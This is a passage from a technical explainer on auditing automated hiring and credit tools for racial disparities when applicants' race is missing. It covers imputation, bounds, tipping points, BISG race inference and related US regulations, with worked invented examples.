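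- **Missing at random:** other information in the records explains any difference between people who answered and people who didn't. Rejected applicants may skip the question more often, but among applicants with the same result, race makes no difference.
- **Missing not at random:** a difference remains even after the auditor accounts for everything in the records. For example, Black applicants who fear discrimination skip the question more often than White applicants with otherwise identical records.

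Terms like "missing not at random" are a poor guide to whether an auditor can safely drop people whose race is unknown. Dropping them gives the right selection rate for a racial group if the tool recommended members who answered the race question as often as members who didn't. If this held within each group, half of the Black applicants and only a tenth of the White ones could skip the question without biasing the ratio of selection rates, even though the data would be missing not at random. Hughes and colleagues make the same point for regression models, as do Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*.

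Dropping people whose race or sex is unknown can also fail when the data are missing at random. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 39% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.78. Everyone it recommends answers the question about race, perhaps because the employer asks again at the interview, but only half of the rejected applicants do. Among the people who answered, the rates are 66.7% and 56.1%, so dropping the others raises the ratio to 0.84 and turns a failing result into a passing one.

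The missing answers would not have changed a different measure, the odds ratio, in this case. The odds of a recommendation (recommended applicants divided by rejected ones) are 1.56 times as high for White applicants as for Black applicants, both in the full data and among those who answered. Hughes and colleagues explain that the odds ratio is unaffected when missingness depends only on the outcome. This no longer holds if rejection changes willingness to answer by different amounts for Black and White applicants.

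Applicants usually answer questions about race and sex before the tool scores them, so a rejection can't cause a blank answer. But blank answers and rejections can still share a cause. Someone applying on a phone, for example, may skip optional questions and also enter a shorter work history, which lowers their score.

An auditor can look for such a link, but the records alone can't distinguish missing at random from missing not at random. In the invented data, 703 of the 933 recommended applicants answered (75.3%), as did 797 of the 1,067 rejected applicants (74.7%). The similar rates are reassuring, but opposite patterns in different groups could cancel out. Suppose 100 of the unknowns are Black and the tool recommended 30 of them. If the White rate is still 50%, the true ratio would be 0.78. Among Black applicants, 81% of those recommended and 71% of those rejected would have answered,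 but the overall figures would still be 75.3% and 74.7%.

Auditors can also compare results from places with few unknowns and places with many. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia*, a study of pain relief given to injured patients before they reached hospital, compared US regions where the share of patients with no recorded race ranged from 4.1% to 48.7%. In its first analysis, the estimates from regions with low, moderate and high shares of unknowns agreed within their margins of error, except for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, a very small group. In its second, the estimates differed notably for that group and for Hispanic patients. An employer's auditor could compare jobs or offices in the same way.

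Dropping people whose race is unknown makes estimates less precise, even when it doesn't bias them. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports an audit of the company's own tool for deciding whether a medical request meets an insurer's rules. The researchers took each patient's race from the medical documents in 7,166 cases, and left a case out of the racial comparison if the documents didn't mention race. The tool's error rates were similar for White and non-White patients, but so few cases remained that the researchers called the evidence on race inconclusive. They chose not to impute the missing data partly because the model's input was limited to what the documents contained. That is a weak reason, since a model can make more errors for a racial group even when its input doesn't include race.

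### Imputing, reweighting and reporting separately

Instead of dropping people whose race is unknown, an auditor can report them as a separate group, impute their race (fill in a plausible value), or reweight the people who answered to also represent those who didn't. The table applies each method to the invented data.

| Treatment of the 500 unknowns | What it assumes | Ratio for Black applicants | Warning sign |
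|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Within each race, skipping the question is unrelated to the recommendation | 0.84 | The ratio differs between offices with few and many unknowns |
| Report them separately | Nothing about their race | 0.84 (0.92 for unknowns) | Their selection rate is outside the range of the known groups |
| Impute the most common race | All 500 are White | 0.87 | The White share is implausibly high |
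| Impute from the known racial mix, ignoring recommendations | Among unknowns, race and recommendation are unrelated | 0.88 | Gaps shrink as the number of unknowns grows |
| Impute from the known mix, separately for recommended and rejected applicants | Among people with the same result, skipping is unrelated to race | 0.84 | New answers from some of the unknowns don't fit the imputed mix |
| Reweight recommended and rejected applicants separately | The same | 0.84 | A few people have very large weights |

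Reporting the unknowns separately lets readers compare their rate with that of people who answered, though it doesn't show how the tool treats any race. The unknowns' rate is 46%, close to the 46.9% for everyone who answered. If it had been 25%, below the rate of every known group, the auditor would have known that people who skipped the question fared differently from people of the same race who answered it.

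The two imputations from the known mix differ only in whether they use the tool's recommendation. If the auditor ignores the recommendation, the tool appears to recommend applicants imputed as Black and those imputed as White at the same rate, 46%, which makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues advise including the outcome in any imputation model.

Reweighting instead uses the same information to count each applicant who answered as more than one person. Of the 933 recommended applicants, 703 answered, so each of them counts as 933/703, or 1.33 people. Of the 1,067 rejected applicants, 797 answered, so each counts as 1,067/797, or 1.34. The weights are almost equal, so the ratio hardly changes.

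Single imputation, in which the auditor fills each blank once, also overstates the strength of the evidence. After the fifth treatment in the table, the data appears to contain about 400 Black and 1,066 White applicants, and z rises from 2.37 to 2.73 although the auditor has no new information. Multiple imputation corrects for this. The auditor fills the blanks at random several times, analyzes each completed dataset, and combines the results with a formula that widens the margin of error when they differ.

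Even multiple imputation has limited value when the missing item is the one an analyst wants to compare groups by. Hughes and colleagues note that records missing only this item contain little information about its effect, unless something else in the data predicts it. *Recovery of information from multiple imputation*, a simulation study, found the same and warned that a poorly fitting imputation model can introduce more bias than dropping incomplete records. It recommends running both analyses and investigating any difference between their results. In a hiring audit with missing race data, imputation therefore helps much only if the auditor has good predictors of race, such as names and addresses.

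### Experiments on missing data and fairness

Most experiments in this area concern a related problem, missing values in the data used to train a model. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, took complete datasets on credit, income and criminal justice and removed values from the predictors, with missingness set at 50%. They trained four kinds of model after deleting incomplete rows or imputing values by one of three methods, and tested every model on complete data. On average, deletion led to the smallest gaps between groups, and filling in the most common value or copying from the most similar records led to the largest. Whether values were removed randomly or in a pattern related to race or sex made no significant difference overall.

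Bhatti and colleagues never hid anyone's race or sex, so their results don't show that dropping unknowns gives a more accurate audit. They also discuss an earlier study of six datasets in which the gap in selection rates was smallest among the rows with missing values. They caution that the gap might be small only because both groups had low rates in those rows. Rates of 5% and 4%, for instance, differ by only one percentage point but have an impact ratio of 0.80.

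*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) gives another, theoretical reason for caution about imputation. It proved that even the most accurate imputation can disadvantage a group when values are missing completely at random within each group. This can happen because one group has more missing values than the other, or because the groups' averages or spreads differ. The paper also proved that no single imputation method is fair for every later use of the data.

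However, rerunning an audit with a different random seed can change its result more often than missing labels do. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used census data to simulate audits that compare five training methods and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. Keeping the labels complete but using a different random seed, and therefore different sampled rows, changed it in 53.8%. Tomar hid the labels only during training and prediction and restored them to measure gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't cover audits in which the auditor also lacks the labels.

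In two public health studies, assigning a race to people whose race was unknown increased the measured absolute disparities (differences between rates). *Modeling the Potential Impact of Missing Race and Ethnicity Data* compared five ways of distributing chlamydia and gonorrhea cases of unknown race among the known groups. Nationally, absolute disparities rose notably under all five, while relative disparities hardly changed. The changes were larger in states with more missing data. A study of COVID-19 summarized by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness found that race or ethnicity was missing from 36% of case reports. Imputing it and correcting for bias increased the absolute gap in infection rates 1.3-fold between Black and White people and 1.6-fold between Hispanic and White people.

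Dropping an infected person removes a case but leaves the population the same size. In a hiring audit, dropping applicants reduces both the number selected and the total number of applicants, so the ratio may not change. A count of the people affected will still be too low. At the White rate, the tool would have recommended 150 of the 300 known Black applicants instead of 126, a shortfall of 24. If another 100 Black applicants were among the unknowns and were recommended at the same rate as the known Black applicants, the shortfall would be 32.

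### Recovering the missing answers

Collecting the missing data is better than any of these adjustments, and sometimes the data are already recorded elsewhere. Banschbach and colleagues sent each arthritis center a list of its missing entries and asked staff to fill them in from the hospital's records. After three rounds over six months, missing race data had fallen by 94%. In England, linking to hospital records supplied an ethnicity for 6.6 million people, leaving 3.8 million without one.

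Children in the arthritis registry whose missing race or ethnicity was later recovered were more often Hispanic or of "other" race than those whose race was already known. Adding them didn't significantly change the estimated racial differences in disease activity. This is weak evidence that the missing data didn't distort the estimates, because the registry initially identified only 105 Black children, and about half of the children missing race or ethnicity also lacked the disease score, compared with 12% of the others.

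An employer should avoid filling in missing race or sex data from a source that covers only successful applicants, such as personnel files. Suppose that, in the invented example, 100 of the applicants of unknown race are Black and 267 are White, with the same selection rates as the applicants whose race is known. If the employer recovers race only for those whom the tool recommended, the Black rate becomes 49% and the White rate 57%, and the ratio between them rises from 0.84 to 0.86. The employer can avoid this problem by asking a random sample of all applicants whose race is unknown, though some will decline again.

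### Unknowns in New York's published audits

Auditors in New York have fewer options, because the city doesn't accept imputed or inferred data. After public comments, DCWP added to the final version of its rule a requirement to publish the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

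In 53% of the audits, at least one published impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the same law, found that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%. *Null Compliance* also suggested that favorable results may be overrepresented, since employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to their tools and therefore whether to publish.

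Three other features make the published ratios hard to interpret:

- **Unreported small groups.** Auditors often used the 2% provision to omit ratios for Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.
- **Ratios above one.** These appeared in 54% of audits, although a ratio to the most-selected group can't exceed one. Most came from a single auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes produced a different comparison group. In another audit, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups above 2% of the data, then published a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate.
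- **Invented test data.** Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. One generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such figures reveal nothing about how a tool treats real applicants.

Some results also appeared in several employers' reports, apparently because the auditor had used the same underlying analysis, so the 116 audits are not 116 independent tests.

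### Bounds for the unknowns

Gerchick and colleagues then calculated how far the missing data could move each ratio. For a group *a* with *a*_app known applicants, of whom the tool selected *a*_sel, and *x* applicants of unknown race or sex, the bounds on the selection rate SR are:

*a*_sel / (*a*_app + *x*) ≤ SR ≤ (*a*_sel + *x*) / (*a*_app + *x*)

Both bounds on the group's selection rate assume that everyone whose race or sex is unknown belongs to the group. The lower bound assumes that the tool selected none of these people, and the upper bound assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each bound by the published rate of the most-selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. Clinical researchers use a similar method for patients who leave a trial. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* describes assuming a good outcome for every lost patient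 in one group and a bad outcome for every lost patient in the other, then reversing the assumptions.

For Black applicants in the invented data, the lower bound is 126/800, or 15.75%, and the upper bound is 626/800, or 78.25%. Dividing by the White rate of 50% gives ratios from 0.32 to 1.57. But the auditor knows that the tool recommended 230 of the 500 people whose race is unknown, which rules out both bounds.

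| Assumption | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Formula used by Gerchick and colleagues | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| 230 of the unknowns were recommended; the White rate stays at 50% | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 230 were recommended; every unknown is Black or White, so the White rate can change | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Exactly 100 unknowns are Black; the White rate stays at 50% | 0.63 | 1.13 |

The worst case of 0.36 occurs if the 270 rejected applicants of unknown race are all Black and the 230 recommended ones are all White. The tool would then have recommended 126 of 570 Black applicants (22.1%) and 630 of 1,030 White applicants (61.2%). The reverse case gives 1.80, which is above the formula's supposed upper bound because the formula holds the White rate constant. The ratio could fall even further, to 0.23, if Black applicants were compared with the most-selected group and the 230 recommended applicants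 of unknown race were instead all American Indian or Alaska Native.

In the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. One objection is that this bound assumes all the unknowns belong to one group, which would never happen. A few unknowns can also be enough to push a small group's bound below 0.8. For a group with a ratio of 1.00, this happens once the number of unknowns exceeds a quarter of the group's size. If that group makes up 4% of known applicants, unknowns equal to just over 1% of known applicants are enough. The 70% figure therefore depends heavily on how many people are unknown and how small the groups are.

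Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold and call the bounds "demonstrative". In an appendix, they describe several alternatives they tried. When they assumed that the unknowns had the same demographic mix as the known applicants, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%. They kept the original assumption because it was the least restrictive and the easiest to explain, and because every version showed that missing data could change the ratios considerably. Their review of research on demographic data collection also suggested that the unknowns were unlikely to have the same mix as the known applicants.

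This reply justifies distrusting the published ratios, but neither percentage estimates how many tools would fail with complete data. Even the 28% is a worst case, since it assumes that the tool selected none of the group's share of the unknowns. In the invented data, that means assuming that 100 of the unknowns are Black and that the tool recommended none of them, although it recommended 46% of the unknowns overall. Auditors could narrow the bounds by publishing that overall rate, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend but New York doesn't require.

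Outside data can further narrow the range of possible fairness results. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate incomplete datasets, such as one with outcomes and another with demographics. It finds every joint distribution consistent with the datasets and reports the range of fairness results across those distributions.

### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis works out what would have to be true of the applicants whose race or sex is unknown to reverse the audit's verdict. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants of unknown race are Black, the same 20% share as among known applicants, and the White rate stays at 50%. To pass the four-fifths rule, the tool must have recommended at least 40% of Black applicants, or 160 of 400. It recommended 126 of the 300 known Black applicants, so it fails if it recommended fewer than 34 of the other 100.

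The tool recommended 42% of the Black applicants who answered the question about race and 46% of all applicants whose race was unknown. A rate below 34% would therefore require Black applicants who skipped the question to have fared noticeably worse than both groups. This is plausible, and someone who knows how the employer collects its data may have reason to believe or doubt it.

The extreme bounds are much less informative than the tipping point because they look similar for very different tools. If the tool had recommended 150 of the 300 known Black applicants, a ratio of 1.00, the formula's lower bound would be 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the actual tool. Both are far below 0.8. The tipping point, however, would fall from 34 recommendations to 10, which shows that this passing result would be much more secure than the actual one.

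An auditor can also find the tipping point for the significance test. If the known White applicants are left unchanged, the gap stops being significant when the tool recommended enough of the applicants of unknown race who are in fact Black. Nobody knows how many of them there are, so the table gives both tipping points for several possibilities.

| Black applicants among the unknowns | Ratio falls below 0.8 if the tool recommended | Gap stops being significant if the tool recommended |
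|---|---|---|
| 50 | fewer than 14 (28%) | 28 or more (56%) |
| 100 | fewer than 34 (34%) | 51 or more (51%) |
| 200 | fewer than 74 (37%) | 97 or more (49%) |
| 300 | fewer than 114 (38%) | 143 or more (48%) |

With 15 or fewer Black unknowns, the ratio can't fall below 0.8. If the tool recommended Black unknowns at the 46% rate for unknowns as a whole, the ratio would still pass the four-fifths rule and the gap would still be significant in every row. The finding of a significant gap is less secure than the four-fifths result when there are many Black unknowns. With 300, a rate of 48% instead of 46% would be enough to make the gap no longer significant.

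## Inferring race from names and addresses

The invented tool's ratio passes, but how secure that result is depends partly on how many of the 500 applicants of unknown race are Black. The employer has their names and addresses, which are both correlated with race in the United States, so an auditor can use them to estimate the probability that each applicant belongs to each racial group.

Lenders and insurers need such estimates more than most employers do, because they often have no self-reported data on race. US law generally bars lenders from asking borrowers about their race, except for home mortgages, where lenders must collect it. The same law forbids racial discrimination in every kind of credit. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that insurers face their own legal limits and have customers who would rather not answer.

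Health researchers had the same difficulty with patient records. In 2009, Elliott and colleagues described Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address, and tested it on members of a health plan who had reported their race. The CFPB later used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans and other non-mortgage credit, and described its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

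### How BISG works

The auditor starts with the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes a table of every surname that at least 100 people hold, showing what share of them belong to each of six groups: Hispanic people of any race, and non-Hispanic people who are White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or multiracial. The table from the 2000 census lists 151,671 surnames and covers about 90% of the population. For instance, 73% of people named Smith are White and 22% are Black.

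Next, the auditor uses geocoding software to find the census area that contains the address. The CFPB prefers the block group, one of the smallest areas for which the census reports race. The auditor then calculates the share of each racial group's national adult population that lives in that area.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two:

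P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in area g. The sum runs over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one of the 500 applicants has a surname whose holders are 60% White, 35% Black and 5% other. The applicant lives in an area with 2 of every 100,000 White people in the country, 10 of every 100,000 Black people and 3 of every 100,000 others.

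| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members in the area, per 100,000 | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | 25% |
| Black | 0.35 | 10 | 3.50 | 72% |
| Other | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 3% |
| All | 1.00 | | 4.85 | 100% |

The address raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 35% to 72% because the area has a far higher Black share than the country as a whole. The area still doesn't have a Black majority. With the 2010 population figures that the CFPB used, it would contain about 3,150 White adults and 2,750 Black adults. A common mistake is to multiply the surname shares by the area's own racial mix. The surname shares already reflect the country's White majority, so this counts that majority twice and would give 65% White and 33% Black here.

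BISG also assumes that, among people of the same race, those with one surname are as likely to live in the area as those with another. Relatives often violate this assumption by sharing a surname and living near each other. Suppose a large White family with the applicant's surname lives in the area, so 10 of every 100,000 White people with that surname live there instead of 2. The correct probabilities would be 62% White and 36% Black, but BISG would still give the applicant a 72% probability of being Black.

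Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each product by the share of that racial group with the person's first name. If 30 of every 10,000 White people have the applicant's first name, compared with 10 of every 10,000 Black people and 20 of every 10,000 others, the products become 36, 35 and 3. The applicant now has a 49% chance of being White, 47% of being Black and 4% of being in another group, so the most likely group changes from Black to White. BIFSG also assumes that, within each race, first names are unrelated to surname and neighborhood. This would be wrong if, say, Black parents in rich and poor areas chose different names.

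### Accuracy by group

Researchers can check these methods only on people who have reported their race. The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, assigning each to the most likely group. The last two columns of the table come from their published counts.

| Group | BISG, mortgage applicants: correlation with reported race | BISG, mortgage applicants: ranking score | BIFSG, voters: classified correctly | BIFSG, voters: classified as White |
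|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 | 0.94 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 0.70 | 0.95 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.94 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.97 | 57% | 21% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.06 | 0.68 | in "all others" | in "all others" |
| Multiracial | 0.05 | 0.68 | in "all others" | in "all others" |
| All others | | | 13% | 41% |

The ranking score, which statisticians call the area under the curve, is the chance that the method gives a random member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than it gives a random non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5.

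BIFSG classified 81% of the voters correctly, but labeling everyone White would have been right for 67%. The 73.9% accuracy that Xin and colleagues give for Black voters is the share of people labeled Black who had reported being Black. BIFSG correctly labeled only 65% of the voters who had reported being Black. An auditor needs both figures to know how many people were wrongly labeled Black and how many Black voters were missed. Some of the errors may come from using ZIP codes, which are much larger than block groups.

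BISG's probabilities can be wrong even when its ranking score is high. Of the 1,680 mortgage applicants it gave a 50% to 60% probability of being Black, only 44% had reported being Black. Adding up the probabilities for all applicants gives an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who reported being Black. This is probably because census tables describe everyone in an area, while mortgage applicants are more likely to be White than adults overall.

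Job applicants can differ from their neighbors in the same way. In the invented data, the auditor can check for this by running BISG on the 1,500 applicants who reported their race and comparing the estimated number of Black applicants with the actual number, 300. The 500 who skipped the question may differ from them, but a method that fails on applicants whose race is known is unlikely to work on the rest.

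BISG is close to useless for the smallest groups. It gave only 21 mortgage applicants a probability above 50% of being American Indian or Alaska Native, and only three of them had reported that identity. Of the 741 applicants who reported more than one race, 682 had a multiracial probability below 10%. The auditor would therefore learn almost nothing new from BISG about the invented tool's group of 20.

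### Patterns in the errors

BISG's errors are related to income and neighborhood, which makes them harder for an auditor to allow for than random errors would be. Suppose someone with the same surname lives in an affluent area that is home to 5 of every 100,000 White people, 1 of every 100,000 Black people and 3 of every 100,000 others. BISG then gives probabilities of 86% White, 10% Black and 4% other. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, an auditor who picks the most likely group will label every Black person with that surname in the area as White.

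Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, report that Argyle and Barber (2024) found this pattern in real records, where BISG often classified minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White. When Chalavadi and colleagues tested BISG on voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, its error rate for Black voters also varied strongly with neighborhood income. Xin and colleagues found larger errors in ZIP codes whose racial mix differed most from the state's. If a hiring tool favors applicants from affluent areas, these errors are related to whom it selects, which can bias the disparity the audit measures.

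Zero counts in the census tables cause a different error. If the census recorded no Asian adults in an area, P(g | r) is zero for Asian people, and BISG gives every applicant there a zero probability of being Asian, whatever their surname. For example, suppose the holders of a surname are 95% Asian, 4% White and 1% Black, and the area has the same White and Black figures as in the first example. BISG would put an applicant with that name at 56% Black, 44% White and 0% Asian. The CFPB switches to a larger area when nobody lives in the block group, but that rule doesn't help when only one racial group is absent. An auditor can avoid the problem by using a larger area or adding a small number to every count.

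Many people get no estimate. The CFPB began with 216,798 mortgage applications and dropped 12%, nearly all because the surname wasn't in the census table. Elliott and colleagues had kept such people and assigned them the racial mix of everyone whose surname is missing from the table. In the three-state test, the software produced a BISG estimate for 89.6% of voters and a BIFSG estimate for 77.5%. At those rates, about 52 of the 500 people of unknown race in the invented data would still have no estimate after BISG, and about 113 after BIFSG.

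### Newer methods

Several researchers have tried to correct these errors. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that Greengard and Gelman addressed the independence assumption by using state voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place. Argyle and Barber added a second model that revises BISG's predictions using income, home value, party registration and other information. This reduced the share of Black people misclassified from 33.5% to 23.1%. However, employers don't have their applicants' party registration, so few auditors could use the method as published.

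Chalavadi and colleagues developed STRATA, a neural network that processes names letter by letter and combines them with 13 census figures about the person's neighborhood. They compared it with older methods on 981,288 voters. ZRP, from Zest AI, uses names and about 200 neighborhood variables.

| Method | Voters with an estimate | Accuracy | Non-White voters classified as White |
|---|---|---|---|
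| BISG | 89.6% | 82.3% | 28.0% |
| BIFSG | 77.5% | 85.9% | 31.2% |
| Argyle and Barber's correction | 100% | 82.2% | 22.7% |
| ZRP | 100% | 86.3% | 22.5% |
| STRATA | 100% | 88.8% | 17.8% |

The BISG and BIFSG rows cover only the people those methods could score. Counting missing estimates as errors lowers their accuracy to about 73% and 66%, respectively. The two rows also cover different sets of people, so they don't show that adding a first name leads the method to label more non-White people as White. In an earlier test by Voicu on 279,000 mortgage applications, adding the first name raised the correlation for Black applicants from 0.71 to 0.75.

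Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for the company behind STRATA, had trained it on other voters from the same three states, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. An earlier version trained without any New York records still correctly classified 87% of small-business borrowers in New York. Even STRATA identified only 5.6% of people outside the four largest groups.

The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of method. In the first version of their paper, Chalavadi and colleagues reported that BISG classified 41.8% of non-White people as White, but that figure came from a different experiment than the one they used for STRATA. They replaced it with the 28.0% in the table.

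Another approach is to improve the estimate of the disparity rather than the estimate of each person's race. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used surnames to do this and reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

### Details that auditors seldom report

An auditor who writes only that she "used BISG" leaves several choices undisclosed, including the census year. The CFPB combined surname data from 2000 with area population data from 2010 because no newer surname table existed, while Xin and colleagues used area data from 2020.

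The size of the area can change which group an applicant most likely belongs to. The CFPB's software used the block group when it located the exact building, but the whole ZIP code when it found only the street or the ZIP code. Suppose a typing error in the house number keeps the software from finding the first applicant's building, and the ZIP code holds 20 of every 100,000 White people, 30 of every 100,000 Black people and 25 of every 100,000 others. The applicant's probability of being Black falls from 72% to 44%, and White becomes the most likely group at 51%.

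Evaluators also have to choose how to handle names. For someone called Smith-Jones, the CFPB looked up Smith and tried Jones only if Smith wasn't in the table. For rare surnames, the Census Bureau hides the count for any racial group with only two to five people. The CFPB divided the total of the hidden counts evenly among those groups.

Results also depend on the software and its version. The CFPB used ArcGIS 10.1 to locate addresses and warned that other programs could give slightly different probabilities. It published its code but notes on its *proxy methodology* page that staff may alter the method for particular analyses, so citing "the CFPB's method" does not fully describe how an analysis was done.

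### The dispute over Ally

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the auto lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing. The agencies had inferred the borrowers' race from their names and addresses. Similar cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank followed in 2015 and 2016.

The lenders' trade association AFSA responded with a study that tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race was known and reported high error rates and significant bias. In 2015, the newspaper American Banker obtained internal documents in which CFPB officials acknowledged that the method might overestimate disparities, according to Auto Dealer Today's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015). Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk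 science" in the title of a report.

The CFPB's figures support part of the criticism, since BISG overcounted Black mortgage applicants by 20%. But Black people made up about 6% of mortgage applicants and 12% of US adults. If the racial makeup of car buyers is closer to that of the general population, BISG would overcount Black car buyers by less. Neither side could check this, because auto lenders don't record race. Overcounting Black borrowers also doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gap between what Black and White borrowers paid, because counting White borrowers as Black can shrink it.

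AFSA also objected that the CFPB had ignored legitimate reasons for price differences, such as loan length and whether the car was new, and perfect data on race would not have settled that disagreement.

### Rules on inferred race

The CFPB now has little reason to use BISG. In April 2026, it published a final rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination. The change took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. NCLC, a consumer-law group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule abandons an interpretation that Congress, courts and regulators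 had supported for 50 years.

Colorado came closest to requiring race inference. A 2021 state law, SB21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have made life insurers that use such data infer every applicant's race with BIFSG. If the approval rate for Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants differed from the White rate by a statistically significant five percentage points or more, the insurer would have had to investigate which variables caused the difference.

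The draft has no category for American Indian or multiracial applicants. It also doesn't specify the census year, the size of the area, the software or how to treat unmatched names, although insurers would have had to explain why they left any applications out. Two insurers with identical records could therefore have followed the draft and reached different results. In 2024, a life insurers' association proposed an alternative that would also allow BISG and other approved methods.

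Colorado has not put the requirement into effect. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but expected them to do so afterward. The division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and extended the exemption until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The exemption now also covers auto and health insurers.

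New York State allows insurers to infer race but doesn't prescribe a method. In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, the state's financial regulator asks insurers to check for unfair discrimination against any protected group whose membership is known to them or can be "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies" (quoted in Katten's *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*). Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* explains that insurers need not collect extra information from customers for this purpose.

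A bias audit in New York City can't use inferred data. An employer could still commission a separate BISG analysis of people whose race is unknown, but it couldn't replace the figures that Local Law 144 requires.

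## Measuring a disparity when race is only inferred

BISG estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group, but calculating an impact ratio requires a selection rate for each group. Auditors commonly turn the probabilities into rates in one of two ways, and the choice can reverse an audit's conclusion.

### Cutoffs and weights

A thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group when the inferred probability passes a cutoff, then compares the groups as if every label were correct. With a cutoff of 80%, an applicant with an 85% probability of being Black counts as Black. The auditor drops an applicant with a 60% probability because they fit neither group. Some auditors use a cutoff of 50% or pick the most likely group.

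A weighted estimator keeps everyone and divides each person among the groups. The applicant with a 60% probability counts as 0.6 of a Black applicant and 0.4 of a White one. The selection rate for group r is then

rate(r) = Σ pᵢ(r) × yᵢ / Σ pᵢ(r)

where pᵢ(r) is the probability that applicant i belongs to group r, and yᵢ is 1 if the tool recommended the applicant and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an employer uses a second invented tool on 1,000 applicants, all Black or White, without asking their race. To keep the arithmetic simple, the applicants' names and addresses produce only three probabilities of being Black.

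| Applicants | Probability of being Black | Recommended | Expected number of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 40 (40%) | 90 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 88 (44%) | 120 |
| 700 | 0.05 | 357 (51%) | 35 |

The three obvious ways to analyze these records give three different ratios.

| Method | Black rate | White rate | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.8 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 0.78 | Fails |
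| Cutoff of 0.5 | 42.7% | 51.0% | 0.84 | Passes |
| Weighted | 43.5% | 50.1% | 0.87 | Passes |

The cutoff of 0.8 drops the middle 200 applicants, who include about half of the Black applicants. Lowering it to 0.5 includes them but counts them all as Black, although about 80 are White. Weighting splits them correctly on average and also counts the roughly 35 Black applicants among the 700 at the bottom of the table. But it gives those 35 the same 51% recommendation rate as the White applicants in that group, which may be wrong.

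All three calculations assume that the race probabilities are accurate. Even if they are, all three ratios may be wrong. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each kind of estimator exaggerates a gap and when it hides one.

### Random errors shrink the gap

In the simplest case, some labels are wrong, but the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends 48% of White applicants and 38% of Black applicants. The gap is 10 points, and the ratio of 0.79 fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose also that 75% of the people labeled Black are Black, and 92% of those labeled White are White.

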